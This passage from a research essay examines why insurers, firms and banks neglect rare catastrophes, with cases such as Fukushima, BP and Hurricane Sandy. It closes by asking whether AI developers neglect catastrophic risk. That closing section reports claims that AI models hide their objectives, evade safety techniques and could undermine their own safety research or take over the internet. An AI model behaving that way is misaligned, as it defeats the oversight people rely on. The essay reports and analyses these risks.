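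Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley proposed one for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that exclusion, a shop might lose cover for an ordinary accident if the injured customer alleged that AI had scheduled the cleaning.

According to Allen, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of requests to remove AI from existing policies. Allen calls this a retreat, but a filing only gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use the one it had filed. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who expects insurers to adopt the exclusions soon but thinks their extent will stay unclear until customers renew their policies.

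Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because many customers rely on the same few AI models. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance of making a $1 million claim. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If all the claims would come from the same fault in one model, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss.

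Ignorance is also a factor. A 2025 survey of the Lloyd's insurance market found that insurers collected little information about how their customers used AI. The reinsurers interviewed in 1993 refused to offer cover when they suspected they were missing important facts, and the Lloyd's insurers had reason to suspect the same. A few specialists do ask customers how they use AI, and some sell AI insurance with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. Allen also cites two legal scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect a larger market to develop, as it did for cyber insurance.

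Meanwhile, insurers still cover a lot of AI risk without charging for it. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re said in February 2026 that general liability insurers did not model or price this risk. In July, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest because it sells AI insurance, estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that did not price it. An insurer can therefore plan to exclude a risk at the next renewal while covering it for free until then.

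Insurers could have added the exclusions without expecting an AI catastrophe, because American lawsuits involving generative AI rose more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025. Still, they have begun to act before a disaster, whereas most of them excluded terrorism and pandemics only after one. Their experience with cyber insurance probably helped.

Insurers may still have overlooked the policies under which an AI catastrophe could cost them the most. The ISO exclusions apply to liability policies, but COVID-19 and much of the damage from NotPetya led to claims under property and business-interruption cover. An AI system that shut down a power grid could lead to the same kinds of claims. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an estimate that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage, roughly three times what insurers paid for September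 11.

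## Do other companies prepare for disasters they have not had?

Insurers have a commercial reason to think about rare losses. A retailer or an electricity company has to consider them alongside its everyday business, and its managers may never have experienced one. Researchers have studied such companies much less than they have studied individuals, and have mostly measured what companies did, which is an imperfect guide to what managers believed.

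### How managers think about unlikely outcomes

March and Shapira's *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987) compared rational choice theory with studies of how executives handle risk. It concluded that managers are quite insensitive to probability estimates and pay more attention to critical performance targets. In *Risk Taking*, Shapira surveyed 700 managers and found that they imagine scenarios instead of estimating probabilities, and try hard to avoid especially dangerous results.

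People who think in scenarios give no weight to disasters they haven't imagined, and they may be too cautious about frightening but unlikely ones.

Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, tested how managers choose when they know that ruin is possible. They offered 224 managers hypothetical choices between losses, such as losing $2 million for certain or taking an even chance of losing $4 million or nothing, and 71% of them tended to prefer the gamble. The researchers then raised the stakes for 75 of the managers and told them that losing $20 million might bankrupt the firm. The number who preferred to play safe rose from 34 to 48.

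Once ruin was possible, 64% of these managers were cautious. According to the paper's abstract, all of them had switched to caution, but many had been cautious already. The detailed results imply that 21 managers became cautious and 7 moved the other way. That is a real effect, though over a third of the managers still gambled with bankruptcy.

These results do not contradict March and Shapira. The experimenters told the managers that a loss would be ruinous, whereas managers at work have to notice this themselves. The choices also began with even odds, so they are weak evidence of how managers would treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin.

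Firms sometimes take more risk when they are in trouble. Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa (2018) found that after hurricanes, moderately distressed firms shut down low-risk parts of their business, which left them with a riskier mix, and then failed unusually often. Highly distressed firms did not make this shift, apparently because their creditors had gained control. Managers of the moderately distressed firms may have understood the danger and taken the risk because creditors would bear much of the loss.

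### Warnings about pandemics before 2020

American listed companies must describe their main risks in their annual reports. Two finance researchers searched the risk sections of 2,427 reports filed in 2018 for terms such as "pandemic," "infectious disease" and "SARS," leaving out health-care companies. Just under 21% contained any of them. *The Spread of COVID-19 Disclosures* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2020) found that 99.6% of 3,644 companies had mentioned COVID-19 by the end of May 2020.

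Experience seems to have influenced which companies gave a warning. The four reports that used the terms most often came from companies whose main market was in Asia, where SARS had struck in 2003. Exposure to the risk seems to have mattered less. Fewer than 6% of oil companies mentioned pandemics, yet oil shares fell by nearly 60% in February and March 2020, partly because of a price war between producers. Shares in the industries that warned most often did very slightly better than the others, though they should have fallen the most if managers had understood their exposure.

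A company's silence about pandemics is weak evidence that its managers thought one unlikely. They may have seen no need to tell investors about a danger to nearly every business. They may also have feared the market's reaction. KLU's *COVID-19 Paper*, a German university's summary of research on reports filed in 2019, suggests that disclosing the risk did not protect a company's share price when the pandemic came. Mentioning the risk is also weak evidence of preparation. The insurance group that used the word "pandemic" most often wrote two paragraphs about it, without specifics. Restaurants mentioned such risks more than most, but they may have meant food scares, because the search terms included "health concerns."

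### What large companies told interviewers

Howard Kunreuther and Michael Useem of the Wharton School led a more direct investigation, in which their team spent five years interviewing finance chiefs, risk managers and other staff at more than 100 large American companies in the S&P 500. Ballesteros and Kunreuther (2018), in *Organizational Decision Making Under Uncertainty Shocks*, report that more than three-quarters had routines for identifying and ranking threats, and that most of these had standard manuals for major disruptions. Boards discussed such events at most of their meetings.

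However, the boards mainly discussed disasters that they or other firms had already suffered. One large retailer prepared for an H5 virus after an outbreak of bird flu. The next influenza outbreak, a couple of years later, was an H1 strain, and the retailer found that its plan did not apply. A manager there concluded that firms can spend a lot of time on detailed plans for disasters that never happen as expected.

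The availability heuristic would explain this focus on past disasters, but so would ordinary learning, because a past outbreak is good evidence that another can happen. The retailer planned too narrowly, though its managers may have judged the overall probability of an epidemic quite well. Ballesteros and Kunreuther think firms make the more general error of treating unpredictable events as though they had known probabilities. Guttentag and Herring's distinction between risk and uncertainty supports this criticism, but also makes it harder to say how much preparation would have been enough.

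Companies can also be surprised by hazards they have often experienced. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Double Whammy*, studied 1,471 IT projects together worth $241 billion and found that extreme cost overruns were much more common than a normal distribution would predict. For example, analysts expected a new computer system at the clothing company Levi Strauss to cost $5 million, before consultants' fees. When the system went live in 2008, the company's three American distribution centers shut down for a week, and it reported a $192.5 million hit to its results. Budzier and Flyvbjerg call decision-makers "blind to thick tails," meaning that they overlook the risk of extreme outcomes. But their data consist of forecasts and outcomes, which don't show whether managers believed the forecasts. A manager may knowingly submit a low forecast to get a project approved.

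### Businesses without insurance

Smaller businesses may know about a hazard but lack the money to prepare for it. *Firms’ Management of Infrequent Shocks* (Collier, Haughwout and colleagues, 2019) found that 39% of the firms harmed by Hurricane Sandy in the New York area in 2012 had taken on debt because of the storm, while only 15% had received insurance payments. Young firms, small firms and those that later had the most trouble borrowing were the least likely to have had insurance.

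Collier and colleagues point out that this pattern fits a rational theory of risk management, in which a firm that cannot easily borrow has to choose between insurance and investment. Suppose a shop faces a 1% chance each year of losing $200,000 and can insure against it for a fair price of $2,000 a year. If the shop could earn a 30% return by spending that money on inventory, insurance would cost it $600 a year in lost profit. Its owner could estimate the risk correctly and still decide not to insure.

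The pattern could still reflect misjudgment, because young firms also have the least experience of storms. Going without insurance hurt some firms afterward. *How Firms Recover after Floods* (Fan, 2025) compared flooded businesses on either side of official floodplain borders and concluded that flood insurance was key to recovery after Sandy.

### Cash reserves after a hurricane

Large listed companies can usually afford some protection, so their choices are more informative. In *Do managers overreact to salient risks*, Dessaint and Matray (2017) used data on 11,948 American companies to study 15 major hurricanes between 1989 and 2008. They compared companies headquartered just outside a disaster area with companies farther away. A nearby hurricane did not make another one more likely over the next two years, so the nearby companies had no new danger to prepare for.

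Even so, six to nine months after the hurricane, they held about $15 million more cash than would otherwise be expected. The difference disappeared within two years. They also became more likely to mention hurricane risk in their official filings, although the share that did so in a given quarter rose only from about 1.3% to 2.1%. The increase in cash was about three times as large at companies that mentioned the risk.

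Dessaint and Matray argue that $15 million was far too much. A company that was hit lost about $14 million of its market value on average, and the neighboring companies had a 6% to 9% chance of being hit, so their expected loss was only $0.8 million to $1.3 million. Comparing the reserve with the expected loss is not entirely fair, because a $1 million reserve would do little for a company facing a $14 million loss, and the company keeps the money if no hurricane comes. The reserve costs the company the interest it gives up. On Dessaint and Matray's figures, that was about $400,000 in the first year, which might be a reasonable price for protection.

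The timing is much harder to defend. The risk was the same before the hurricane, just after it and two years later, but the companies held extra cash only in the middle period. They should have held it all along or not at all. Managers must therefore have worried too little in quiet years, too much after a hurricane, or both, and the availability heuristic predicts both errors.

The evidence that managers worried too much is stronger. Investors valued each extra dollar of cash at these companies 29 cents less than at companies farther away, which suggests that they thought the extra cash was wasteful. The evidence that managers worried too little in quiet years is that companies in places at risk of hurricanes generally held no more cash than companies elsewhere, unless the probability of a disaster was above roughly 10% to 15%. Dessaint and Matray caution that other differences between the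 companies, or the cost of adjusting reserves, could explain this.

Rational learning cannot explain how quickly the reserves shrank. In Dessaint and Matray's example, a manager first estimates a 6% chance of a hurricane each year, with moderate uncertainty equivalent to having seen four hurricanes in about 67 years. One more hurricane raises the estimate to 7.5%. By the method used earlier for floods, the estimate would take nearly 17 years without a hurricane to return to 6%, but the companies' cash returned to normal in less than two years.

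The neighboring companies' sales, profits and investment did not change significantly, which suggests that the hurricane did not affect them indirectly, for example by disrupting the local economy. Companies hundreds of miles away that were vulnerable to hurricanes also saved more cash, and American companies in earthquake zones did the same after violent earthquakes abroad.

Companies saved more cash the first and second time a hurricane passed nearby, but not the third. Large companies reacted less than small ones, partly because they could borrow more easily and partly, it seems, because they made more decisions in committees. However, Alok, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk*, found that even professional fund managers close to a disaster avoided shares in the affected area much more than distant managers did, and that this aversion also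 faded with time.

### What the owner of Fukushima Daiichi knew

Cash reserves are only indirect evidence of what managers believe. For the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan's official inquiries established which estimates the managers had seen and when. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami about 14 to 15 meters high flooded the plant and disabled most of its backup power, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), already had an estimate that almost exactly matched the wave's height. Ballesteros and Kunreuther repeat a claim that scientists had put the probability of a hundred-foot tsunami there close to zero, but the wave that flooded the plant was only about half that height.

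| Year | Estimated height | Basis | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 meters | A tsunami recorded nearby in 1960 | Built the reactors on ground 10 meters above sea level |
| 2002 | 5.7 meters | A new method from Japan's civil engineering society | Adjusted some seawater pumps |
| 2008 | 15.7 meters | A government panel's warning about earthquakes off the coast | Asked the engineering society to study the question |
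| 2008 | About 9 meters | A model of a tsunami in the year 869 | Left this to further study as well |
| 2009 | 6.1 meters | The 2002 method with newer data | Adjusted the pumps again |

The government panel warned in 2002 that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none was on record. It put the chance for any particular stretch at about 6% in thirty years, or roughly 0.2% a year. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that the tsunami from such an earthquake could reach 15.7 meters at the plant. Its executives regarded that figure as hypothetical and asked for more research. They told the nuclear regulator about it on March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster.

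In 2012, Japan's parliamentary inquiry called the Fukushima accident man-made. It found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. So the managers had considered such a tsunami and knew how much damage it could do.

The executives had some grounds for doubt, because experts disagreed about the panel's warning. The 2011 earthquake was much larger than the one the panel had described, so the estimate was partly right by luck. A sea wall would have taken about four years to build, so one begun in mid-2008 would not have been ready in time. Japanese courts later acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence.

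But a 0.2% yearly chance of a nuclear disaster adds up to about 4% over twenty years, and TEPCO could have taken cheaper precautions while it waited, such as waterproofing the rooms that held the backup generators. The owner of the Tokai Daini plant, farther down the coast, did act without having had a disaster. It raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps to about 6.1 meters after the local government published a new tsunami assessment in 2007. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 meters at the plant, and two of the three backup generators kept running.

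Fukushima does not fit the simple explanation that managers forget a danger when nothing has happened for a long time, because new estimates should have made TEPCO more concerned. The executives may have treated a small probability as zero, as the threshold heuristic implies, or they may have taken it seriously but put off an expensive decision. Limited liability may also have weakened their reasons to act.

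### BP's decision to leave large losses uninsured

In the early 1990s, the oil company BP decided to insure many of its small losses but generally not those above $10 million. Players in the 1970s farming game had also insured against likely, small losses and ignored the rare, large one. But BP had worked out its reasons, which the economists Neil Doherty and Clifford Smith described in 1993.

Many insurers competed to cover BP's small losses, and they were good at handling claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly explains that when large firms buy insurance even though they can spread their own risks, it is often for help with claims and with preventing losses.

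Large losses were different because few insurers could cover them, BP often knew more than the insurers about its own refineries and oil rigs, and disputes over large claims were expensive. BP could also absorb such losses itself. Suppose a $400 million refinery fire had a 1% chance each year, for an expected annual loss of $4 million, and insurance against it cost $8 million a year. BP would be paying twice the expected loss to insure against a fire that would cost it only about 1.3% of its $30 billion value.

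A decision to go without insurance therefore does not show that managers have underestimated a risk. But BP's reasoning depended on its losses being small relative to its size. In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill that eventually cost BP more than $60 billion. Even a $1.5 billion insurance policy would have covered less than 3% of that. The spill cost more than the whole company had been worth when it chose to go without insurance, so BP could no longer assume that it could easily absorb any loss its operations might cause.

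## Is the neglect a bias or a response to incentives?

A firm can go unprotected without misjudging the danger. BP, for example, calculated that it was better off leaving its largest losses uninsured. Disaster myopia attributes neglect to a mistaken belief about the danger, but four other common explanations do not. Owners may ignore harm beyond what they can lose, or expect the government to rescue the firm. Managers may expect to leave before the loss occurs, or have more pressing uses for their time than planning for a rare event.

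### When the harm is larger than the firm

Limited liability can make owners indifferent to most of the damage their firm might do. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they can't pay more than they have. In the same way, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on its safety.

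Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year. The owners can lose only their $10 billion, so their expected loss is $10 million a year. Myopic owners, who treat the probability as zero, expect to lose nothing. Limited liability therefore explains $990 million (99%) of the $1 billion gap between society's expected loss and what myopic owners expect to lose, and bias explains the remaining $10 million.

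Bias explains more of the gap when the disaster is smaller. If the harm were $8 billion and fell entirely on the firm, society and well-informed owners would both expect to lose $8 million a year, and bias would explain the whole gap. If the harm were $20 billion, bias and incentives would each explain half.

It would be a mistake to conclude that making owners pay for all the harm would solve 99% of the problem in the first example. The table shows the owners' expected yearly loss there:

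| | Owners can lose at most $10 billion | Owners must pay for all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| They know the probability is 0.1% | $10 million | $1 billion |
| They treat the probability as zero | nothing | nothing |

Full liability has no effect on myopic owners, because they treat the probability of a disaster as zero and so expect to pay nothing. Correcting their belief without changing their liability closes only 1% of the gap, so closing all of it requires both changes.

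The price of the precautions that a firm refuses can help separate the two causes. A safety measure that halves the probability of the $1,000 billion disaster is worth $500 million a year to society but only $5 million to well-informed owners. They will refuse it if it costs $50 million a year, but if it costs $2 million, only owners who misjudge or overlook the danger will refuse it. By this standard, TEPCO's failure to waterproof the rooms that held Fukushima's backup generators is stronger evidence of misjudgment or inattention than its delay over an expensive sea wall.

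Owners may have more to lose than the firm's present assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which the owners of a bankrupt firm also lose its future profits. If the firm in the example had $10 billion of assets and its owners expected future profits worth another $20 billion, their expected loss would be $30 million a year, which is still only 3% of society's.

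In the same model, a firm that is already close to failing for commercial reasons takes less care, because spending on safety brings bankruptcy nearer. Researchers have found that firms with low profit margins do have less safe products or more workplace injuries, although the reason may just be that they lack the money for safety.

Limited liability can also explain why a bank keeps lending to a borrower in trouble. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of capital left and could lend another $3 billion to prevent a default. If the new loan fails completely, the shareholders lose $1 billion and the bank's creditors and insurers lose the other $2 billion. Guttentag and Herring warn of this danger when a bank's capital is smaller than the rescue loan. The shareholders might approve the loan even if they knew the odds were poor.

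### Two changes in the law

A change in the law can show how much liability matters, because it changes what people stand to lose without changing the danger. In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for environmental damage that they could not pay for themselves. Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that small firms' environmental record then improved substantially and their output fell. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers also broke water-protection rules less often, and those with the worst records left the industry. Large drillers' violations did not change, as one would expect if they already had enough assets at stake.

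The Texas result does not rule out bias. An insurance premium is a regular bill, so even a driller who had never thought about a spill would notice it. Limited liability better explains the difference between small and large drillers, unless small drillers were also worse at judging the risk.

In nineteenth-century New England, new marital property laws reduced what creditors could take from bankers who married after the laws took effect. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, compared banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a law took effect borrowed more relative to their capital, admitted losses later, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest where the managers' liability had fallen most.

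This is good evidence that incentives matter. It also suggests that these bankers did not treat the probability of failure as zero, because a banker who did would not have cared how much he was liable for, though they could still have underestimated it. But neither study concerns a very rare disaster, since drillers commit water violations regularly and many bankers of the 1870s would have remembered the panic of 1857.

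### Rescues and short careers

A firm that expects a government rescue has less to fear from a disaster. In the first example, a 50% chance of a rescue that left the owners' stake intact would cut their expected loss from $10 million to $5 million a year.

Governments often protect a bank's creditors but not its owners. When the authorities guaranteed the debts of Continental Illinois in 1984, its managers and shareholders still lost heavily. But such a rescue may encourage risk by reassuring lenders who would otherwise charge a reckless bank more or refuse to lend to it.

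Banks that expect a rescue have a reason to take the same risks as their rivals. Guttentag and Herring argue that a government is more likely to help if many banks are in trouble at once, so each bank is safer keeping its capital and its exposure to each country close to those of its peers. A purely myopic bank would have no such reason to copy its rivals. However, similar behavior is only weak evidence that banks expect a rescue, since competition can also lead them to make the same loans.

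Managers may neglect a danger even when the owners would bear the whole loss. If a shock has a 2% chance of hitting each year, a loan officer who plans to change jobs in three years has about a 6% chance of still being there when it does. The rarer the shock, the less likely it is to affect the person who took the risk. A consultant told Guttentag and Herring that most large American banks tied executives' incentive pay to annual performance.

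A bank can also become less careful without anyone changing their estimate of the risk. Guttentag and Herring describe how, in a lending boom, the loan officers who bring in profits gain influence over policy, while the staff who are supposed to limit the bank's exposure lose it, even though they may have judged the danger correctly. Accounting makes this worse because banks usually set money aside for losses that have already happened, are about to happen or occur regularly, and American tax law discouraged them from saving for rare ones.

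These explanations are hard to reconcile with the evidence on how bankers handled their own money, because bankers who saw the crash coming and expected others to pay for it should have protected themselves better.

### When thinking ahead is costly

In Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model from the first section, people know the probability of a rare event but have little attention to spare for it. Limited liability makes them think about it even less, including when it caps their losses at the same level in normal times and in the rare event. Because they have thought less about the rare event, they make larger mistakes in it and are more likely to reach the cap. Beyond the cap, somebody else pays for their mistakes, so a better plan would save them nothing.

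Suppose the rare event is sixteen times less likely than normal times, a mistake of a given size causes the same loss in both, and people have three bits of attention to divide between them. Without limited liability, people devote half a bit to the rare event and two and a half bits to normal times. Their average loss from mistakes is sixteen times as large in the rare event as in normal times.

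Suppose limited liability caps their loss at four times the average loss in the rare event. In the model, where mistakes follow a normal distribution, they would reach this cap in about 5% of rare events. The same cap is 64 times the average loss in normal times, so they would practically never reach it then. A little extra thought about the rare event is now worth about a quarter less to them, while thought about normal times is worth as much as before. Once they adjust, they spend only about a third of a bit on the rare event.

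In this model, limited liability makes the lack of preparation a problem for society. If people bore all the consequences of their mistakes and their decisions did not affect one another, they would divide their attention as a government concerned with everyone's welfare would want. Being unprepared for a disaster is not always a failure, because planning for one takes time away from everyday problems.

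A large company can hire more planners if it has too few. *Information Processing and Limited Liability* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) models this case by letting people buy as much thinking as they want at a fixed price per unit. Limited liability still leads them to buy less, and the reduction is largest for very bad and very unlikely events.

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt apply their model to the American officials who dealt with Lehman Brothers in September 2008. They use the price of insurance against a Lehman default to calculate that investors gave it an annual probability of about 0.2% before August 2007 and about 3% in the following year, so investors thought a default was unlikely but possible. On the weekend before the bankruptcy, officials and bankers spent nearly all their time planning a sale and little planning what to do if no buyer came forward. The officials let Lehman fail,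 then within days offered large amounts of public money to other institutions.

The officials' change of course suggests that they were unprepared, but they may also have learned something from the panic that better planning would not have revealed. Market prices also don't show what the officials believed. They would have planned just as little if they had thought the sale was almost certain to go through.

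### Can careful firms survive?

The bank in the first section's example should set aside $20 million a year against a shock. If it has lent $5 billion, it must charge borrowers an extra 0.4 percentage points of interest to cover this. A rival that ignores the shock can leave out the extra interest and look just as profitable. The careful bank must then either match the rival's rate, and bear the risk without compensation, or lose business.

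Guttentag and Herring's selection argument depends on the shock being rare, since careless lenders would otherwise fail before they could take much of the market. If careless lenders start with 10% of all lending and their loans grow 10% a year faster than everyone else's, they will have half the market after about 23 years. If the shock has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance that they get that far without one is about 63%.

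New competitors were common in international banking before the debt crisis. Between 1973 and 1980, an average of 66 institutions a year entered the market for large international bank loans (Euroloans) for the first time. In a survey that Guttentag and Herring cite, 70% of banks said aggressive pricing by newcomers was a very important source of pressure on their profit margins.

Lower margins can also lead banks to hold less capital. A bank that earns $100 million on $1 billion of capital makes a 10% return. If competition cuts its profit to $80 million, it can still report a 10% return by reducing its capital to $800 million. But a $1 billion loss, which would previously have used up all its capital, would now leave it unable to pay all its debts. Once its competitors have done the same, its managers can cite them as proof that $800 million is normal.

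The selection argument does not require bias in either the careful bank or the careless one. The careful bank's managers may see the danger and still lose customers or cut their prices. The careless bank may undercut its rivals because it has little to lose or expects a rescue. Harrington and Danzon's research on liability insurance fits this incentive-based version better. Honest errors could also be enough, as in the winner's curse, where the lender that most underestimates the risk offers the lowest price.

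The argument is weaker when customers care whether the firm is safe. A borrower who already has the money loses little if the bank later fails, but an airline passenger cares a lot about how well the airline maintains its planes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that market forces encourage safety more when the likely victims are customers than when they are outsiders. A careful bank might also hope to buy its failed rivals cheaply after a shock. That would work only if its owners accepted lower returns for decades and the government let the rivals fail.

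Selection, in which careless companies replace careful ones, cannot explain every change in caution. After a nearby hurricane, the same companies built up cash and then ran it down.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

A firm can neglect a danger for several reasons at once. Haldane blamed both myopia and perverse incentives for the failure of banks' stress tests, according to *BoE stability chief calls for stress war games*. The table shows what would point to each cause and which remedy would address it most directly:

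| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | Neglect is worst where the harm would exceed the firm's value | Compulsory insurance or more of the owners' assets at stake |
| Expected rescue | Firms prefer risks that their rivals share | Charging for the protection, or making owners and creditors bear losses |
| Short careers | Neglect is worst where pay is immediate and managers move often | Delayed pay or personal liability |
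| Cost of attention | Managers give a sensible probability but have no plan | Required plans and rehearsals |
| Biased belief | Caution fades faster than the evidence justifies, and firms refuse cheap protection for themselves | Better information, or rules that apply whatever managers believe |

Incentives explain the hurricane evidence least well, because a storm that passed nearby did not change the companies' liability, their chance of a bailout or the length of their managers' careers. Bank lending before a crisis is harder to interpret, because a long boom can both lower the perceived risk and strengthen managers' incentives to ignore it.

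Stricter liability is a good remedy only for firms that see the danger, and even then the exact rule matters. Suppose proper care would cost the $10 billion firm $8 million a year and halve its 0.1% chance of disaster. If the firm is liable for any accident it causes, care reduces the owners' expected loss from $10 million to $5 million, a saving smaller than the cost of care. If the firm is liable only when it has been negligent, proper care reduces the expected loss from $10 million to zero, so the owners will pay for it. Shavell shows that a negligence rule can therefore produce proper care even in firms that could not pay for all the harm. But courts must know what proper care is, and a myopic owner would not pay for it under either rule.

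Compulsory insurance can influence both kinds of firm, because it replaces an unlikely loss with a regular payment. In the example, a fair premium for the full $1,000 billion would be $1 billion a year, or a tenth of the firm's value. If the firm could not afford that, society might be better off without its business. But no insurer could pay such a claim, and an insurer that also ignored the danger would charge too little.

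Insurance can also reduce care if the insurer cannot see what the firm is doing. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. Without insurance, the utility might train its staff well because it could lose everything it owns. With full insurance, it has less reason to do so unless better training lowers its premium. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) reaches the same conclusion about insurers that cannot observe how careful their customers are.

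The government could instead require firms to own enough to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell objects that this would shut out some useful businesses. A chemical plant might have a small chance of causing millions of dollars of damage, but expected losses of only $100,000. Its owners might be willing to pay the $100,000 but not have millions in assets. The requirement would not help with bias either, because having more assets does not make a firm less likely to ignore a danger.

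Safety rules work regardless of what the firm believes or how much it owns, as long as somebody enforces them. But the regulator has to know which precautions to require, and it may have been through the same quiet period as the firm and so underestimate the risk too. A firm that complies can also ignore any harm that remains, so too many firms may enter a dangerous business.

Better information is a natural remedy for bias and may be enough if the firm would suffer most of the damage, but it achieves much less if most of the damage would fall on others. In the original example, myopic owners persuaded that the probability is 0.1% would have reason to spend up to $10 million a year on preventing the disaster, while society would be willing to spend up to $1 billion.

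## Do AI developers neglect catastrophic risk?

Better information would do little to change a company that already thinks the danger is serious. Several frontier AI developers say publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and some of their employees put the chance of human extinction above 10%. If these companies neglect the danger, it is probably not because they underestimate it, as Guttentag and Herring argued bankers did. But there are reasons to expect AI companies to attract people who underestimate risks, and to reward them for it.

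### A young industry with optimistic founders

Cristian Trout gave those reasons in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025). He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that could gain from the insurance mandate he proposes. He says the company did not fund the research, which the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported.

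Trout starts from the AI industry's youth. When he wrote, no developer had more than a few years of experience with the technology, safety standards were still changing, and the industry had not had a major accident to learn from. Citing Kunreuther and Useem's work on large American companies, he argues that older firms manage rare risks better if their industry has already been through a catastrophe. He concedes that insurers lack accident data too, but expects them to study catastrophes more carefully than developers do because pricing risk is their business.

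Trout also points to the people who run startups. Researchers have found that entrepreneurs are more optimistic, overconfident and willing to take risks than most people, and Trout thinks the way investors finance startups is partly responsible. Suppose a venture fund puts $10 million into each of twenty startups. If they all play safe and double the money, the fund ends up with $400 million. If they all take a 5% chance of returning $1 billion and otherwise lose everything, the fund can expect $1 billion, so it will prefer them to gamble even though it knows most will fail. The investors in this example judge the odds correctly, so venture finance can produce reckless companies even without any bias.

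Competition may then favor the developer that sees the least danger. Trout applies the winner's curse to AI, arguing that the developer willing to build the most powerful AI agents fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the risks, and that no catastrophe has yet corrected that mistake.

Good intentions would not solve this, because if several well-meaning developers each decide for themselves whether a system is safe to release, the one that most underestimates the danger decides for everybody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is about 23%, and with nine developers it is about 37%.

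This is a plausible account of why AI developers might neglect catastrophes, but it contains little direct evidence that they do. The research on founders concerns entrepreneurs in general. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta is a large listed company, so neither depends on venture capital. Founders' optimism is also not disaster myopia in the strict sense, because they may think an AI catastrophe is quite likely and still trust their own companies to avoid causing one.

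### What developers say about the danger

In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed an S-1, the document an American company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also admitted that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had already got around them.

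Some of the warnings were specific. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including its safety research. A model with unintended aims could therefore undermine the work meant to control it. Anthropic said its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so it might become less able to measure how well they were aligned with human intentions. It also warned that a catastrophe could cost more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could pay.

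Ortutay (2026) notes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing. They took up 38 of more than 250 pages in the filing of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. But many of Anthropic's pages dealt with ordinary dangers, such as losing key staff or running short of computing power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company played down existential risk by mentioning it only briefly and in the passive voice. Writing that "concerns have been raised" leaves open whether the managers share them.

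Shareholders can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its S-1, but the company has little to fear from including one that never materializes. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's managers thought a catastrophe possible, but weak evidence of how likely they thought it was. The pandemic warnings in older annual reports had the same limitation.

People at Anthropic have given more precise estimates elsewhere. Nolan reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher resigned from the company in September 2026, accusing AI developers of "gambling with our lives," and that a colleague then put the odds of extinction above 10%.

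These figures are far too high for people to plausibly round down to zero. Even 5%, which Lehman's analysts gave to the housing meltdown and then did not pursue, seemed a high cut-off. The figures are, however, totals over an unstated period. Spread evenly over twenty years, 10% is about 0.5% a year and 25% is about 1.4%. The imaginary bank managers in the first section ignored anything below 1.5% a year, so a manager who thinks only about the coming year could neglect even a danger of this size. But Amodei does not seem to think the danger is remote. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage (Amodei, 2026).

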